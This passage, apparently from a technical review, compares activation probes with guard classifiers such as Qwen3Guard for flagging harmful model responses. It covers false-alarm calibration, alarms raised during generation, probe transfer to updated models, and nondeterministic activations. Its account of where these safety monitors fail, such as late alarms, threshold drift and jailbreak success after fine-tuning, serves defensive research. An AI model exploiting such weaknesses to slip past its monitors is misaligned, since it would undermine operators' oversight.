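The laboratory studies use private models and data, so outsiders can't easily check their comparisons. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) makes a similar comparison with open models. The researchers generated responses with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained four kinds of probe on its layer-48 activations. They compared the probes with two text classifiers, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Qwen3Guard, a ready-made guard model with 4 billion parameters. Every probe and classifier judged whether a response was harmful, without identifying the kind of harm.

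For this test, the researchers set thresholds on separate calibration data to give a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful responses caught | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% |
| last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% |
| rolling-window probe | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% |
| attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5% | 3.9% |
| fine-tuned Qwen | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
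| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% |

The AUROCs are close, but the text classifiers have a clearer advantage at this threshold. Qwen3Guard caught more harmful responses than the mean probe, with about half as many false alarms. All four probes exceeded the 1% target for the false-alarm rate, by factors of 2.5 to 6.8. With a 5% target, the mean probe's actual false-alarm rate was 19.0% and Qwen3Guard's was 5.6%.

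Such calibration errors add up across heads. If 14 heads each had an actual rate of 3.9% instead of 1%, independent errors would raise the combined rate from 13% to 43%. Guan and colleagues tested only general harm detectors, so it isn't known whether category heads on the same activations would all drift in the same direction. Many probably would if the cause were a change in the style of harmless text.

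Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as many additional operations as a rolling-window probe that reuses the model's activations. McKenzie and colleagues calculated a similar ratio for high-stakes probes.

Guan and colleagues also ran the detectors while the model was still writing. They set thresholds using the highest score in each harmless response, since a single alarm is enough to interrupt the model. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% of harmful responses, and in the median detected case it raised its first alarm after 3.4% of the text. The rolling-window probe caught 91.3% and raised its first alarm after a median of 14.3% of the text, but it gave false alarms on only 1.7% of harmless responses, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3Guard. The fine-tuned Qwen classifier caught only 57.5%, despite its excellent AUROC on complete responses.

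An early alarm may still come after the harmful part of a response. Dangerous instructions could appear within the first 10% of a long response, and the study records only the alarm's relative position. The results suggest that an operator should choose a detector by testing it the way it will be used, because performance on complete responses didn't predict performance during generation.

### When the model underneath changes

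Companies update their models often, and a probe trained on one version may not work on the next. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each has two successors, its developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on a stronger model's output. Tsatsos used the 450 prompts in XSTest to train a harmful-request probe on each base model, then applied it unchanged to both successors.

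The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probe's AUROC on held-out XSTest prompt types changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

The formula for transfer between harms also explains why a sizeable rotation lowers the old probe's AUROC only slightly. In the reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B, the direction had rotated by 35.1°, and a probe trained on that model reached an AUROC of 0.930. The old probe, trained on the base model, should keep cos 35.1°, or 82%, of the class separation, giving an AUROC of about 0.886. It reached 0.897, compared with 0.908 on the base model. It may have exceeded the predicted value because part of the rotation was along directions that don't affect its output.

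Tsatsos also tracked 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness.

These results cover one general detector per model. Separate heads for each category could be more fragile, because telling fraud from privacy violations depends on smaller differences than telling harmful from harmless. If an update rotates the directions for all harms together, the heads should keep their relationships to one another, but nobody appears to have measured this. An operator could check by recomputing the cross-category table after each update.

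Thresholds were less reliable than rankings, even without a change of model. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts, and on the same base models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At the probes' default threshold, where the estimated probability of harm is one half, the share of prompts flagged was:

| Prompts | Flagged on the four base models |
|---|---|
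| toxic prompts from OR-Bench | 59–81% |
| harmless but harmful-sounding prompts from OR-Bench | 29–42% |
| ordinary instructions from Alpaca | 0–3% |

Measuring the false-positive rate on ordinary instructions would therefore miss most of the problem. Some of the apparent false alarms may be labelling errors, since the labels came from OR-Bench's own moderation process, but such errors are unlikely to explain why a third of the harmless-sounding set was flagged.

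On the reasoning models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding but harmless prompts. The probes' AUROC on OR-Bench hardly changed, which suggests that scores rose for toxic and harmless prompts alike. Tsatsos recommends recalibrating for each new dataset, and these figures suggest recalibrating for each new model too. An operator can set a new threshold for a target false-positive rate using only harmless texts, which takes less work than collecting new examples of every harm. The operator would still need some harmful examples to check how many the head now misses.

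A probe can also stay on an old model, which then reads the new model's responses. Guan and colleagues tested this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to resist jailbreaks. Further fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised the success rate of two kinds of jailbreak from 5.8% to 50.0%. They then passed the model's responses through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which still had a working rolling-window probe, and replaced flagged responses with refusals. The success rate fell to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. But this requires running a second large model on every response, so the probe no longer saves compute.

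### The same model with different rounding

Even an unchanged model can give slightly different activations for the same text. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they process at once, and because they round after each addition, the order can change the result. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested how much this affects probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not, so the results are only indirect evidence about harm heads.

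Khatri trained each probe with one batch size and number format, then checked whether its verdicts on the same examples changed under other batch sizes and formats. When the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. If the verdicts of 14 harm heads changed at the same rate, at most 1.1% of prompts would have any changed verdict. The share would probably be lower with strict thresholds, because few harmless prompts score near them.

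Verdicts changed more often while the model was writing, in 2.8% of cases, mostly because the text itself changed. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, two runs with different batch sizes had diverged by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. When the generated tokens had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% when they matched. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size never changed the generated tokens.

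Average accuracy can hide these changes, since some verdicts become correct while others become wrong. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example. For a harm detector that reads responses, recording each response's exact text would also help, because rerunning a prompt may produce a different response with a different correct label.

One configuration failed completely because some of Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded the largest number that float16, another 16-bit format, can represent. Every activation Khatri recorded from the middle layer onwards was invalid, so no probe could have worked on those activations, whatever its task. More generally, a weakness in a shared layer can affect every head that reads it.
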